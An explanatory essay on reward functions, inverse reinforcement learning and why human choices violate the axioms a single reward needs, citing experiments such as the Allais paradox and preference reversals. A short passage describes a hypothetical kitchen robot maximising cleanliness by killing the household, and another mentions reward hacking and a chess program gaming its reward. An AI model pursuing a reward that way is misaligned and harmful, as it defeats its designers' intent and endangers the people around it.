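# Learning reward functions from human behaviour: why people do not optimise a simple reward, and what that means for human-like AI

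## Rewards, behaviour and the problem of inferring one from the other

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error, builds agents that try to maximise their total reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour, usually a person's, and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Researchers want to infer rewards because people leave most of what they value unstated and could not write all of it down if asked. But human behaviour does not fit any simple reward function, so anyone who infers one must also assume something about how people's actions relate to what they want.

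Both directions use the same mathematics, and a drive to work is enough to show it.

### A commute as a decision process

A woman drives to her office each morning by one of two routes. The ring road always takes forty minutes. The bridge takes twenty minutes on three mornings out of four and an hour on the other, when traffic is heavy. She cannot tell before she leaves how long the bridge will take.

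A Markov decision process (MDP) describes her problem in five parts. The states are the situations she can be in, such as at home, at a clear bridge or at a jammed bridge. The actions are what she can do in each state. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, so setting out for the bridge leads to a clear one with probability 0.75 and a jammed one with probability 0.25. The reward function gives −1 for every ten minutes on the road. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

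"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) treats this as a restriction on the description rather than on the world, because the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If a radio bulletin about an accident changes the odds of a delay on the bridge, the state has to include having heard the bulletin.

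Her return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

We can set γ = 1 here because every trip ends. The return is then −4 for the ring road and either −2 or −6 for the bridge. With γ = 0.9, the ring road's return is about −3.4 because later minutes count less. With γ = 0, only the first ten minutes count, so both routes have a return of −1 and she has no reason to prefer either.

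A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the bridge" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". A value function gives the expected return from a state, V(s), for someone who follows a particular policy. Its close relative, the action-value function Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. From a clear bridge she has ten minutes left, a value of −1. From a jammed one she has fifty, a value of −5. So, with γ = 1,

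Q(home, bridge) = −1 + 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−5) = −3,

while Q(home, ring road) = −4. The pattern in that sum, immediate reward plus the average value of whatever comes next, is the Bellman equation, and most reinforcement learning algorithms rest on it. The optimal policy is to take the bridge every day, even though on one morning in four she would have done better on the ring road.

Designers express a task's goal as a reward, such as +1 for winning at chess or −1 for each moment a robot spends in a maze. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be expressed this way.

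### Choosing well most of the time

Real drivers sometimes take the ring road even when the bridge is the better route. If we assume that drivers always choose optimally, that choice has probability zero under every reward function that favours the bridge, so a single such trip rules out all of those functions. Rawat and Rust (2026) call this problem statistical degeneracy in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer rewards from behaviour. Researchers therefore need a behavioural model, an assumption that links a person's reward function to their actions, that allows for choices that look wrong.

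The usual one is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

The probability of choosing an option is its exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all options. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If two options have values 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and more than 99% at β = 5. At β = 0, both options are equally likely. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the values, so the routes with values −3 and −4 give the same percentages. The size of the gap depends on the units of reward. If the reward were −1 per minute, the gap would be 10, and β = 0.1 would give the same probabilities as β = 1 did before.

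Two papers give different justifications for the Boltzmann formula. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human movement for robots, traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on which others are available. If an option's desirability also grows exponentially with its reward, the Boltzmann formula follows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from information theory, as the rule that makes the fewest further assumptions about how a person chooses, given that they do satisfactorily on average.

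Economists can derive the Boltzmann formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the random utility models that Rawat and Rust describe, the driver picks the best route every day, but her reward includes small daily shocks that she can see and the researcher cannot. If those shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the researcher sees exactly the Boltzmann percentages, with 1/β as the scale of the shocks. The researcher therefore cannot tell, from how often she takes each route, whether she makes mistakes or always chooses the best route for reasons the researcher cannot see.

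One of the formula's known defects is that it counts duplicate options separately. Suppose the city opens a second ring road identical to the first. The driver has no new reason to avoid the bridge, yet at β = 1 the predicted share of bridge mornings falls from 73% to 58% because the worse option now appears twice. *LESS is More* discusses this problem because a robot watching a person move must compare whole paths, and each path has many near-copies. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that the Boltzmann policy is the only one that satisfies a strengthened form of Luce's condition and a few other conditions. Pitis offers these conditions as a standard for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people, and accepts that Luce's condition fails when options resemble one another.

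Boltzmann rationality with fixed values also leaves out learning. A driver new to the city may try the ring road in the first week to find out how long it takes. In that model, the choice counts as an error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes this point and pairs the Boltzmann formula with a running estimate of the reward that approaches the true reward over time.

Despite these objections, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decisions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward function from people's comparisons between pairs of model outputs. Practitioners normally use one fixed β for all the comparisons, but the paper proposes a β that varies with how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

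### The inverse problem

A researcher may know the roads and the traffic but not the driver's reward. The researcher also has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the driver's states and actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains the demonstrations, given an MDP whose reward function is missing.

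If the records show that she takes the ring road 73% of the time, then at β = 1 it must be worth one unit more to her than the bridge. On travel time alone it is worth one unit less. The difference of two units, equivalent to twenty minutes of driving, could mean that she hates bridges. It could also mean that she believes the bridge jams on three mornings out of four. In that case she expects the bridge to take fifty minutes, and travel time fully explains her behaviour. A researcher who assumes that she knows the true odds will then wrongly infer that she dislikes bridges.

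Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and one of the two original reasons for studying it was scientific. Arora and Doshi report that Russell thought IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify directly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) likewise propose using it to find the reward function that a natural system optimises. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples.

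The other, practical reason is that for many tasks nobody can write the reward by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2017), in their encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. A good driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, frequency of lane changes and distance from the kerb, and engineers often work hard to adjust the weights until the resulting behaviour looks right. Sutton and Barto warn that a simpler reward can backfire, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even if it loses the game. Ng and Russell hoped that a machine could acquire the skill by watching someone who already has it.

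Imitation learning skips the reward and copies the policy directly. Inferring the reward is less direct, but a reward can still help to predict behaviour after a change that makes the copied policy useless. If the city closes a bridge, a policy of taking the bridge no longer works, but knowing how much a driver minds each extra minute still helps to predict her detour. Economists need the same kind of prediction when they study government policies with no precedent. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past data alone could not show what a lower tax would do. The study instead estimated car buyers' preferences, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

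The McGill slides rightly call it a "presupposition" of IRL that the reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. An error in the inferred reward transfers just as easily, so the researcher who wrongly inferred that the driver hates bridges will predict that the driver avoids them everywhere.

### Four things that go by the name of reward

Much confusion in this field comes from a few words, "reward", "value" and "utility", that do several jobs.

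In machine learning, reward is primarily a training signal, a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a policy. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* illustrates how powerful this signal is with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. AlphaZero gets better and better at winning Othello if it receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but swapping the signs makes it get better and better at losing.

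Neuroscientists also use the word "reward" for signals in the brain, which they can record from neurons and relate to what an animal learns and chooses. Sutton and Barto treat even these signals as part of the agent's environment because, although the body presumably computes the reward, the agent cannot change that computation at will.

Economists use "utility" in a weaker sense. If a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, they choose as if maximising some function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous theorem of this kind in the 1940s. The function summarises the person's choices and need not correspond to anything in their head.

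What a person cares about on reflection can also differ from what their behaviour suggests. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so even a perfect record of preferences would leave out the reasons and values behind them. If the driver stops for a pastry every morning but resolves every evening to give it up, a utility function that summarises her mornings will assign a high value to pastry, even though her considered view does not.

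IRL only produces a summary of choices under an assumed behavioural model. A biologist may hope that this summary matches a signal in the brain. An engineer will use it to train a machine, usually hoping that it also captures what the person cares about. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, which a good fit to behaviour does not provide.

### What "simple" can mean

For any record of human behaviour, there is a reward function that fits it perfectly. Given a complete record of someone's life, we can include the date and time in the state and assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. But this reward function doesn't explain why the person did any of it. The more interesting claim is that no simple reward function explains human behaviour, and people who make this claim mean at least four different things by it.

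People who call a reward function simple may mean that it is short to write down. Reward functions in the full technical sense vary widely in length. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known early success in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight. Rawat and Rust report that the route-preference function researchers fitted to Google Maps trips has 360 million parameters.

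They may mean that the reward is a single number, which ranks everything against everything else. But the driver may not have decided how many minutes of her time equal a slightly higher risk to the child in the back seat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such cases are common enough that models should have several separate values, or allow gaps in the ranking.

A "simple" reward may also mean one that depends only on the present state. If a driver likes variety and hates to take the same route two days running, no reward based only on "home, Tuesday morning" can express that preference. Precup, Littman, Singh and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks no such reward function exists.

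Finally, they may mean that the reward is fixed over time. But a driver wants different things from the same street when hungry than when fed, and having a child can change what someone wants from a commute for years.

These properties trade off against one another. If the state includes yesterday's route, the driver's hunger and her child's age, the reward again depends only on the present and stays fixed. But the reward is then much longer to write down, and the researcher has to observe the driver's hunger.

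## What a single reward function can and cannot express

A reward function that rewards people for whatever they did fits any record of their behaviour. A similar method makes any deterministic policy, one that picks a single action in each state, optimal. We give 0 to the action the policy picks and −1 to every other action, so following the policy returns 0 and departing from it returns less. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a paper on what happens when machines optimise a flawed reward, proves that every policy is optimal for some reward. But a policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one. If the driver tosses a coin to choose between two routes, both must earn 0, so taking the bridge every day is also optimal.

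A reward that only copies a driver's policy doesn't help predict what the driver will do when the city opens a tram line. The claim that people maximise a reward is meaningful only if we require the reward to be much simpler than the behaviour it explains and to predict what people do in situations where nobody has yet observed them.

### Two hypotheses about reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can usefully think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the hypothesis to 2004. It does not require the number to be easy to write down.

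In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) make a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent in its environment. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble could lead an agent to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. The paper accepts that a suitably chosen reward can produce any behaviour, but describes its own thesis as "much stronger" because it holds that the abilities should appear without anyone having written them into the reward.

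If a simple reward can produce complicated behaviour in a complicated environment, then complicated behaviour is weak evidence of a complicated reward. A squirrel's cunning could come from the forest and the other squirrels, and much of what people do could come from a few simple drives in a complicated world. The variety of human behaviour would therefore not be enough to show that human rewards are complex.

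TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis of Silver and colleagues "so vague as to be almost meaningless". The criticism has some merit, because they do not specify which reward or environment they mean, and it is hard to name an observation that would refute them. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) criticises another of their examples, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. The robot could do this by destroying every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. A designer could add constraints to the reward, but would then be supplying knowledge that the robot was supposed to acquire by itself.

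Glukhov makes a similar point about entrepreneurs, who on average earn little from their innovations. We can still say that they maximise a reward if we include in it a sense of calling, personal fulfilment and the norms of their culture. But the reward then contains most of the complexity of their surroundings, and nobody can tell what they are maximising. The example of the murderous kitchen robot shows that a reward simple enough to state in a word can produce capable behaviour that is nothing like what a person wanted. It does not refute Silver and colleagues, since the robot would need plenty of intelligence to carry out its plan.

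### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions that goals must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, the full sequences of what an agent has observed and done. Because actions often have uncertain results, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. Four of the conditions are the consistency axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

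Completeness requires that, for every pair of gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being equally happy with an apple or a banana counts as indifference, but being unable to compare two options violates completeness. A small bonus helps to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. If we add a coin to the apple, the indifferent person takes the apple. Someone torn between a career in medicine and one in music will probably still be torn if the medical job pays ten pounds more.

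Transitivity means that if the driver prefers the bridge to the ring road and the ring road to the train, she must also prefer the bridge to the train, so her preferences cannot form a cycle.

Independence is about gambles that have a part in common. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and you can toss one of two coins with the same weighting. One gives you an apple on heads, the other gives you a banana on heads, and both give you chocolate on tails. Independence requires you to choose the coin with the apple, however likely tails may be. People reliably violate independence in experiments, which the next section describes, even though it sounds hard to dispute.

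Suppose the driver prefers a safe twenty-minute trip to a safe forty-minute one, and prefers either to a crash that injures her child. Continuity then requires some probability of a crash, perhaps one in a billion, at which she is indifferent between the safe forty-minute trip and a twenty-minute trip with that risk. A parent who says that no saving of time could justify any additional risk to a child rejects continuity. Few parents live by that rule, since most drive their children on unnecessary trips.

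Anyone whose preferences meet these four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function u over histories. Bowling and colleagues point out that this already gives Sutton a reward. We can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far:

r(step; history) = u(history followed by step) − u(history)

These differences add up over a lifetime to the utility of the whole life. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so an agent needs a complete memory to compute it. A Markov reward, the kind used in a Markov decision process (MDP), depends only on the present state and action.

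To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two futures A and B, and put the same experience t in front of both. The axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. An earlier experience may shrink the difference between two futures, but it may not reverse their order. A driver who likes variety breaks this axiom. After a day on the bridge she prefers the ring road, and after a day on the ring road she prefers the bridge, so the same two futures change places according to what came before.

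Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount factor represent them. The discount factor may vary from step to step, and the preferences determine it, so a designer who picks a constant one for convenience makes a further assumption about what the person wants. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

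Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence that people violate the axioms by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. A person can have consistent goals and pursue them badly. This defends the reward hypothesis as a claim about goals, but anyone doing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has only the behaviour and must decide which inconsistencies are mistakes and which belong to the goal.

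### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The earlier result that some tasks have no Markov reward comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice's task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
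- an ordering of policies, for example into great, good and bad ones, with some left unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, such as one that favours reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty.

For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. For example, suppose a security robot patrols a ring of rooms, and its state is the room it is in. The owner is happy for it to go clockwise or anticlockwise all night, but does not want it to turn back, because it might then miss some rooms. We want a reward that makes only these two policies optimal.

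Suppose that some reward makes both patrols optimal from every room. Let V\*(s) be the highest return available from room s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the return from making move a there and acting optimally afterwards. Always going clockwise achieves V\*(s), so

Q\*(s, clockwise) = V\*(s) in every room.

Always going anticlockwise achieves it too, so

Q\*(s, anticlockwise) = V\*(s) in every room.

Both moves are therefore optimal in every room, and any policy that makes only optimal moves is itself optimal. One such policy goes clockwise in room 1 and anticlockwise in room 2, so the robot moves back and forth between those two rooms. Any reward that makes both patrols optimal also makes this policy optimal, so no Markov reward can make only the two patrols optimal. Changing the discount factor does not help, because the argument does not depend on its value.

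A reward function also cannot make one patrol slightly better than the other while ranking both above every other policy. At least one of the patrols would then be suboptimal, say the anticlockwise one. Then there is a room where switching to clockwise raises the return, and switching in that room alone gives a policy at least as good as the anticlockwise patrol from every starting room. But the owner wanted this new policy to rank below both patrols, because it turns back.

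For other tasks, this extra latitude is enough. Suppose Alice wants Bob to brush his teeth in the morning, in the evening or both. If all three policies have to be equally good, brushing can't change the reward at either time, so never brushing is just as good. If Alice only needs the three acceptable policies to beat never brushing, a reward of +1 for each brushing works.

Abel and colleagues developed polynomial-time algorithms that, given an environment and a task, either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. They applied one of these algorithms to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that captured them, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies do not represent human goals well,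 so we cannot use the experiment to estimate how many of those goals a Markov reward would miss. But it does show that the failures occur beyond a few contrived examples.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. This matters if we require a reward to predict behaviour in new situations. A researcher could find one reward that fits a driver's goals perfectly in Leeds and another that does so in Lyon, even though no single reward fits them in both cities.

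### Goods without a common scale

Another objection is that some values may not reduce to a single number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take this objection from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Others, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. Chang notes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that writing down a reward function rules out goals of both kinds.

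The argument is stronger for incomparable goods, because they violate completeness directly. When goods lack only a common unit, the axioms can supply one. If someone can say at what odds they would give up a guaranteed breakfast for a chance of a walk, their answer puts the two on one scale, even if they had never compared them that way. The answer doesn't show whether people already have such odds in mind or make them up when a researcher asks.

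Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, argue from the mathematics of trade-offs. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that some reasonable compromises are not optimal under any weighting. Suppose three jobs score as follows on pay and free time:

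| Job | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10 | 0 |
| Beach bar | 0 | 10 |
| School | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a job at a bank rates 10 for pay and 0 for free time, a job at a beach bar rates 0 for pay and 10 for free time, and a job at a school rates 4 on both. If pay has weight w and free time has weight 1 − w, the bank scores 10w, the beach bar scores 10(1 − w) and the school scores 4. Either the bank or the beach bar always scores at least 5, so the school never scores highest. Yet someone who cannot bear to be either poor or overworked would sensibly choose the school.

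A single number can express that choice if it is, for example, the lower of the two scores. But when pay and free time build up over many years, the lower of the two totals is generally not the sum of the yearly minimums. Someone who works hard for ten years and rests for the next ten can end up with plenty of both, even though every year looks unbalanced. A reward function can reward balance over a lifetime only if the state includes the running totals.

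Some goals cannot always be expressed as a single reward. Under a lexicographic ordering, one objective always comes first and the others only break ties. For example, a parent may put a child's safety before any amount of time saved. If there are only a few outcomes and each is certain, a large enough penalty for injury produces the same ordering. But if the risk of injury can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is large enough, and the preference violates continuity.

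Goals with a limit on an average violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many trips as possible but allows an average of at most two complaints a day. Driver A makes ten trips a day and gets one complaint. Driver B makes fourteen trips but gets three complaints, which is over the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm tosses a coin each day and, on tails, sends out driver C, who makes six trips and gets no complaints. With A on heads, the firm averages eight trips and half a complaint. With B on heads, it averages ten trips and one and a half complaints, which is within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that their theorem does not cover such goals.

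Vamplew and colleagues conclude that agents should have a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective, and they describe a single reward as the special case where the vector has one entry. To act, the agent also needs a rule for choosing between vectors, such as one that is better on pay and one that is better on free time. If that rule satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, it amounts to a single utility function. The dispute is therefore about whether a sensible person may violate the axioms, of which completeness and continuity are the easiest to give up. Vamplew and colleagues also have a practical argument that does not depend on the answer. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adapt quickly when their relative importance changes, and can explain which trade-off it made.

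### The price of adding memory

Defenders of reward can answer many of these examples well by adding information to the state. For the patrolling robot, the state only needs to include the direction of its last move. A reward of −1 for turning back then makes both patrols optimal and the shuttling worse. For the driver who likes variety, the state needs to include yesterday's route.

The same repair works for some attitudes to risk. Suppose a worker receives a bonus of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and can then earn another 1 through overtime. If she always works overtime, her income is either 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. If she works overtime only when she gets no bonus, her income is always 1. Someone who dislikes uncertainty enough will prefer the steady income, but her decision about overtime then depends on a past bonus. A Markov reward can express this preference if the state includes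 the bonus.

In the extreme version of this reply, the state includes the entire history, and the four classical axioms are then enough. But the number of possible histories grows very fast. With two routes and 250 working days, there are 2²⁵⁰ possible years of commuting, or about 10⁷⁵, whereas remembering only yesterday's route doubles the number of states. A reward that assigns a separate number to each possible year is hardly simpler than the recipe of 0 and −1 at the start of this section, and no researcher could estimate it from one driver's records. In practice, the reply works only when a small amount of memory is enough, and someone has to work out what to remember.

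Researchers have designed many ways to specify goals that lie between a Markov reward and a full history. A reward machine, for instance, switches between several reward functions when certain events occur. Linear temporal logic states goals with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list eleven goal languages, including Markov reward, and rate most of the others as more expressive. They argue that Markov rewards are appealing largely because they are easy to compute with, since the standard planning and learning algorithms work on them directly.

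*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen languages for specifying objectives and finds none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express a task that the other cannot. The most expressive languages include arbitrary functions of the whole history, which are generally intractable.

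Subramani and colleagues add that many existing methods for learning rewards from people assume a Markov reward. Suppose we apply such a method to the driver who alternates between her two routes, using a state that includes only that she is at home in the morning. She takes each route half the time, so the method assigns them equal reward and gives each a 50% chance for tomorrow, even though knowing today's route would be enough to predict tomorrow's exactly.

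## What experiments on human choice and learning show

The previous section gave the axioms that preferences must satisfy for a reward function to represent them. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have tested whether people's choices satisfy such axioms. Psychologists have also tested whether people learn from rewards in roughly the way a reinforcement learning algorithm does. Both lines of research matter for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which depends on an accurate model of behaviour.

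### The Allais choices

Independence requires that a part two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a thought experiment to challenge it. You first choose between two options:

- A: 100 million francs for certain;
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

Then you choose between two more:

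- C: an 11% chance of 100 million, and otherwise nothing;
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500). Preferring D to C means the opposite, 0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100). No utilities satisfy both inequalities. A and B share an 89% chance of 100 million, and Allais produced C and D by replacing that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence says that the replacement should make no difference.

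If random mistakes were the only reason people chose A and D, the mirror-image pattern, B and C, should be just as common. Under Boltzmann rationality, only the gap between two values affects the choice, and the gap between A and B is the same as the gap between C and D, so a person should choose A exactly as often as C.

It often isn't. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. In one, which Conlisk ran in 1989 with hypothetical prizes of up to $5 million, 44% of 236 people chose A and D and only 7% chose B and C.

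But the effect depends heavily on the details of the experiment. When Conlisk presented the same prizes as a lottery in three steps, 11% of people chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C. In a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller with small real prizes, only 6 of 74 people violated expected utility in either direction. The reverse pattern, B and C, tends to appear when the riskier option splits the probability evenly between the best and worst prizes. In one such experiment, 56% of 155 people chose B and C.

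Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is fragile, and they regard a theory that explains nine people in ten as remarkably successful. That is fair for small, simple gambles, but choosing B and C violates independence just as choosing A and D does. Conlisk's two versions also offered the same prizes at the same odds, and a reward function that depends only on prizes can't reproduce a change in choices that comes from how the gambles are presented.

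### Preferring one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people's preference between two bets can reverse depending on the question a researcher asks. They paired bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average of $3.94.

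173 students chose which bet they would rather play from pairs containing a safe bet and a long shot. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it. But 127 of the students set a higher price on the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that unreliable answers alone could not produce such a lopsided pattern.

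They argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, supported this explanation. Raising the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's made people more likely to price it higher, but no more likely to choose it. Raising the long shot's possible loss made people less likely to choose it, but had no such effect on prices.

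Lichtenstein and Slovic then gave 14 students careful training, let them reconsider every answer and had them play the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. Six students still reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenter tried to talk these eleven out of reversing, if necessary by describing a "money pump". Suppose a student values the long shot at 500 points and the safe bet at 400, but would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter sells the student the long shot for 500, swaps it for the safe bet and buys the safe bet back for 400. The student has lost 100 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

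Six of the eleven changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. Most of them came to treat the inconsistency as a mistake, which nobody could have known from their bets alone.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect outside student samples when they repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals even for bets that lose money on average.

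A researcher who inferred utilities from these people's choices would conclude that they value the safe bet more, and one who used their prices would conclude the reverse. Collecting more of the same data would only make each researcher more confident. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned in 1971 that attempts to infer utilities from bids or choices "should be regarded with suspicion".

### Values that depend on the alternatives

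The value people learn to place on an option also depends on the options it appeared alongside. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, asked 60 people to learn by trial and error which of two symbols was better. One pair paid €1 or nothing, another paid 10 cents or nothing, and two more involved losses of the same sizes. In every pair, the better symbol gave the good outcome 75% of the time and the worse one 25%.

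The researchers then mixed up the pairs. The better 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents. People still chose the 7.5-cent symbol in 71% of the comparisons that included it, but the 25-cent symbol in only 41% of its comparisons. They preferred the 7.5-cent symbol even when the two appeared together. They also chose a symbol with an average loss of 2.5 cents more often than one with an average gain of 2.5 cents, because the losing symbol had been the better of its original pair.

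Bavard and colleagues explain this by supposing that people partly record an outcome relative to its pair, with 1 for the better outcome and 0 for the worse, whatever the stakes. In the model that fitted best, the reward a person learns from is

ω × (relative outcome) + (1 − ω) × (outcome in euros),

where ω is between 0 and 1. The 7.5-cent symbol then has a learned value of 0.75 × [ω + 0.1 × (1 − ω)], and the 25-cent symbol has a value of 0.25. The cheaper symbol wins as soon as ω exceeds about 0.26, so a modest amount of relative coding is enough to reverse the order.

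This adjustment, known as range adaptation, rescales outcomes so that a learner can tell small differences apart when everything on offer is small. A model that learned only from the amounts in euros showed a larger drop in performance from the €1 pairs to the 10-cent pairs than people did. The disadvantage of range adaptation appears only when an option is offered alongside different alternatives.

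*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) proposes instead that people may give themselves an internal reward, on top of the money, for achieving the goal of the task, such as finding the better symbol. In one of its datasets, 75 people chose between options that lost a little on average but had been the best in their set and options that gained a little but had not been the best in theirs. They picked the more profitable option only 40% of the time. A model with this internal reward and a model with range adaptation both fit the behaviour adequately.

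This disagreement affects how we should infer rewards from behaviour. If range adaptation is the right explanation, people care about money but judge each amount relative to the range available, and we might want to correct for that. If the internal reward is real, people also care about succeeding, and the correction would remove something they value from the inferred reward.

### Preferences that flip with delay

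A constant discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every day of delay. Psychologists often describe human impatience better with a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. In its simplest form, an amount A that arrives after D days has the value

V = A / (1 + D).

Suppose a reward's value is its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. Most people are far more patient than this formula implies, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. If you can have £50 today or £100 in two days, the £50 is worth 50/1 = 50 and the £100 is worth 100/3, or about 33, so you take the £50. If both are delayed by another ten days, the £50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the £100 is worth 100/13, or about 7.7, so you prefer to wait for the £100. With one extra day of delay, both are worth 25, and with any longer delay you prefer the £100.

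With a constant γ, the order can't flip, because adding ten days to both delays multiplies both values by γ¹⁰ and leaves their ratio unchanged. The flip also violates the axiom of temporal γ-indifference.

After the ten days, the hyperbolic discounter who planned to wait for £100 will take the £50 instead. The driver who resolves each evening to give up her pastry but buys one each morning may be discounting this way.

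But someone with entirely consistent preferences can give the same answers on a questionnaire. Suppose a person has no impatience but suspects that promised payments fall through at a constant daily rate λ, which they do not know. If they assign each possible rate a probability density of e^(−λ), the chance that a payment survives D days is the average of e^(−λD) over that density, which is exactly 1/(1 + D).

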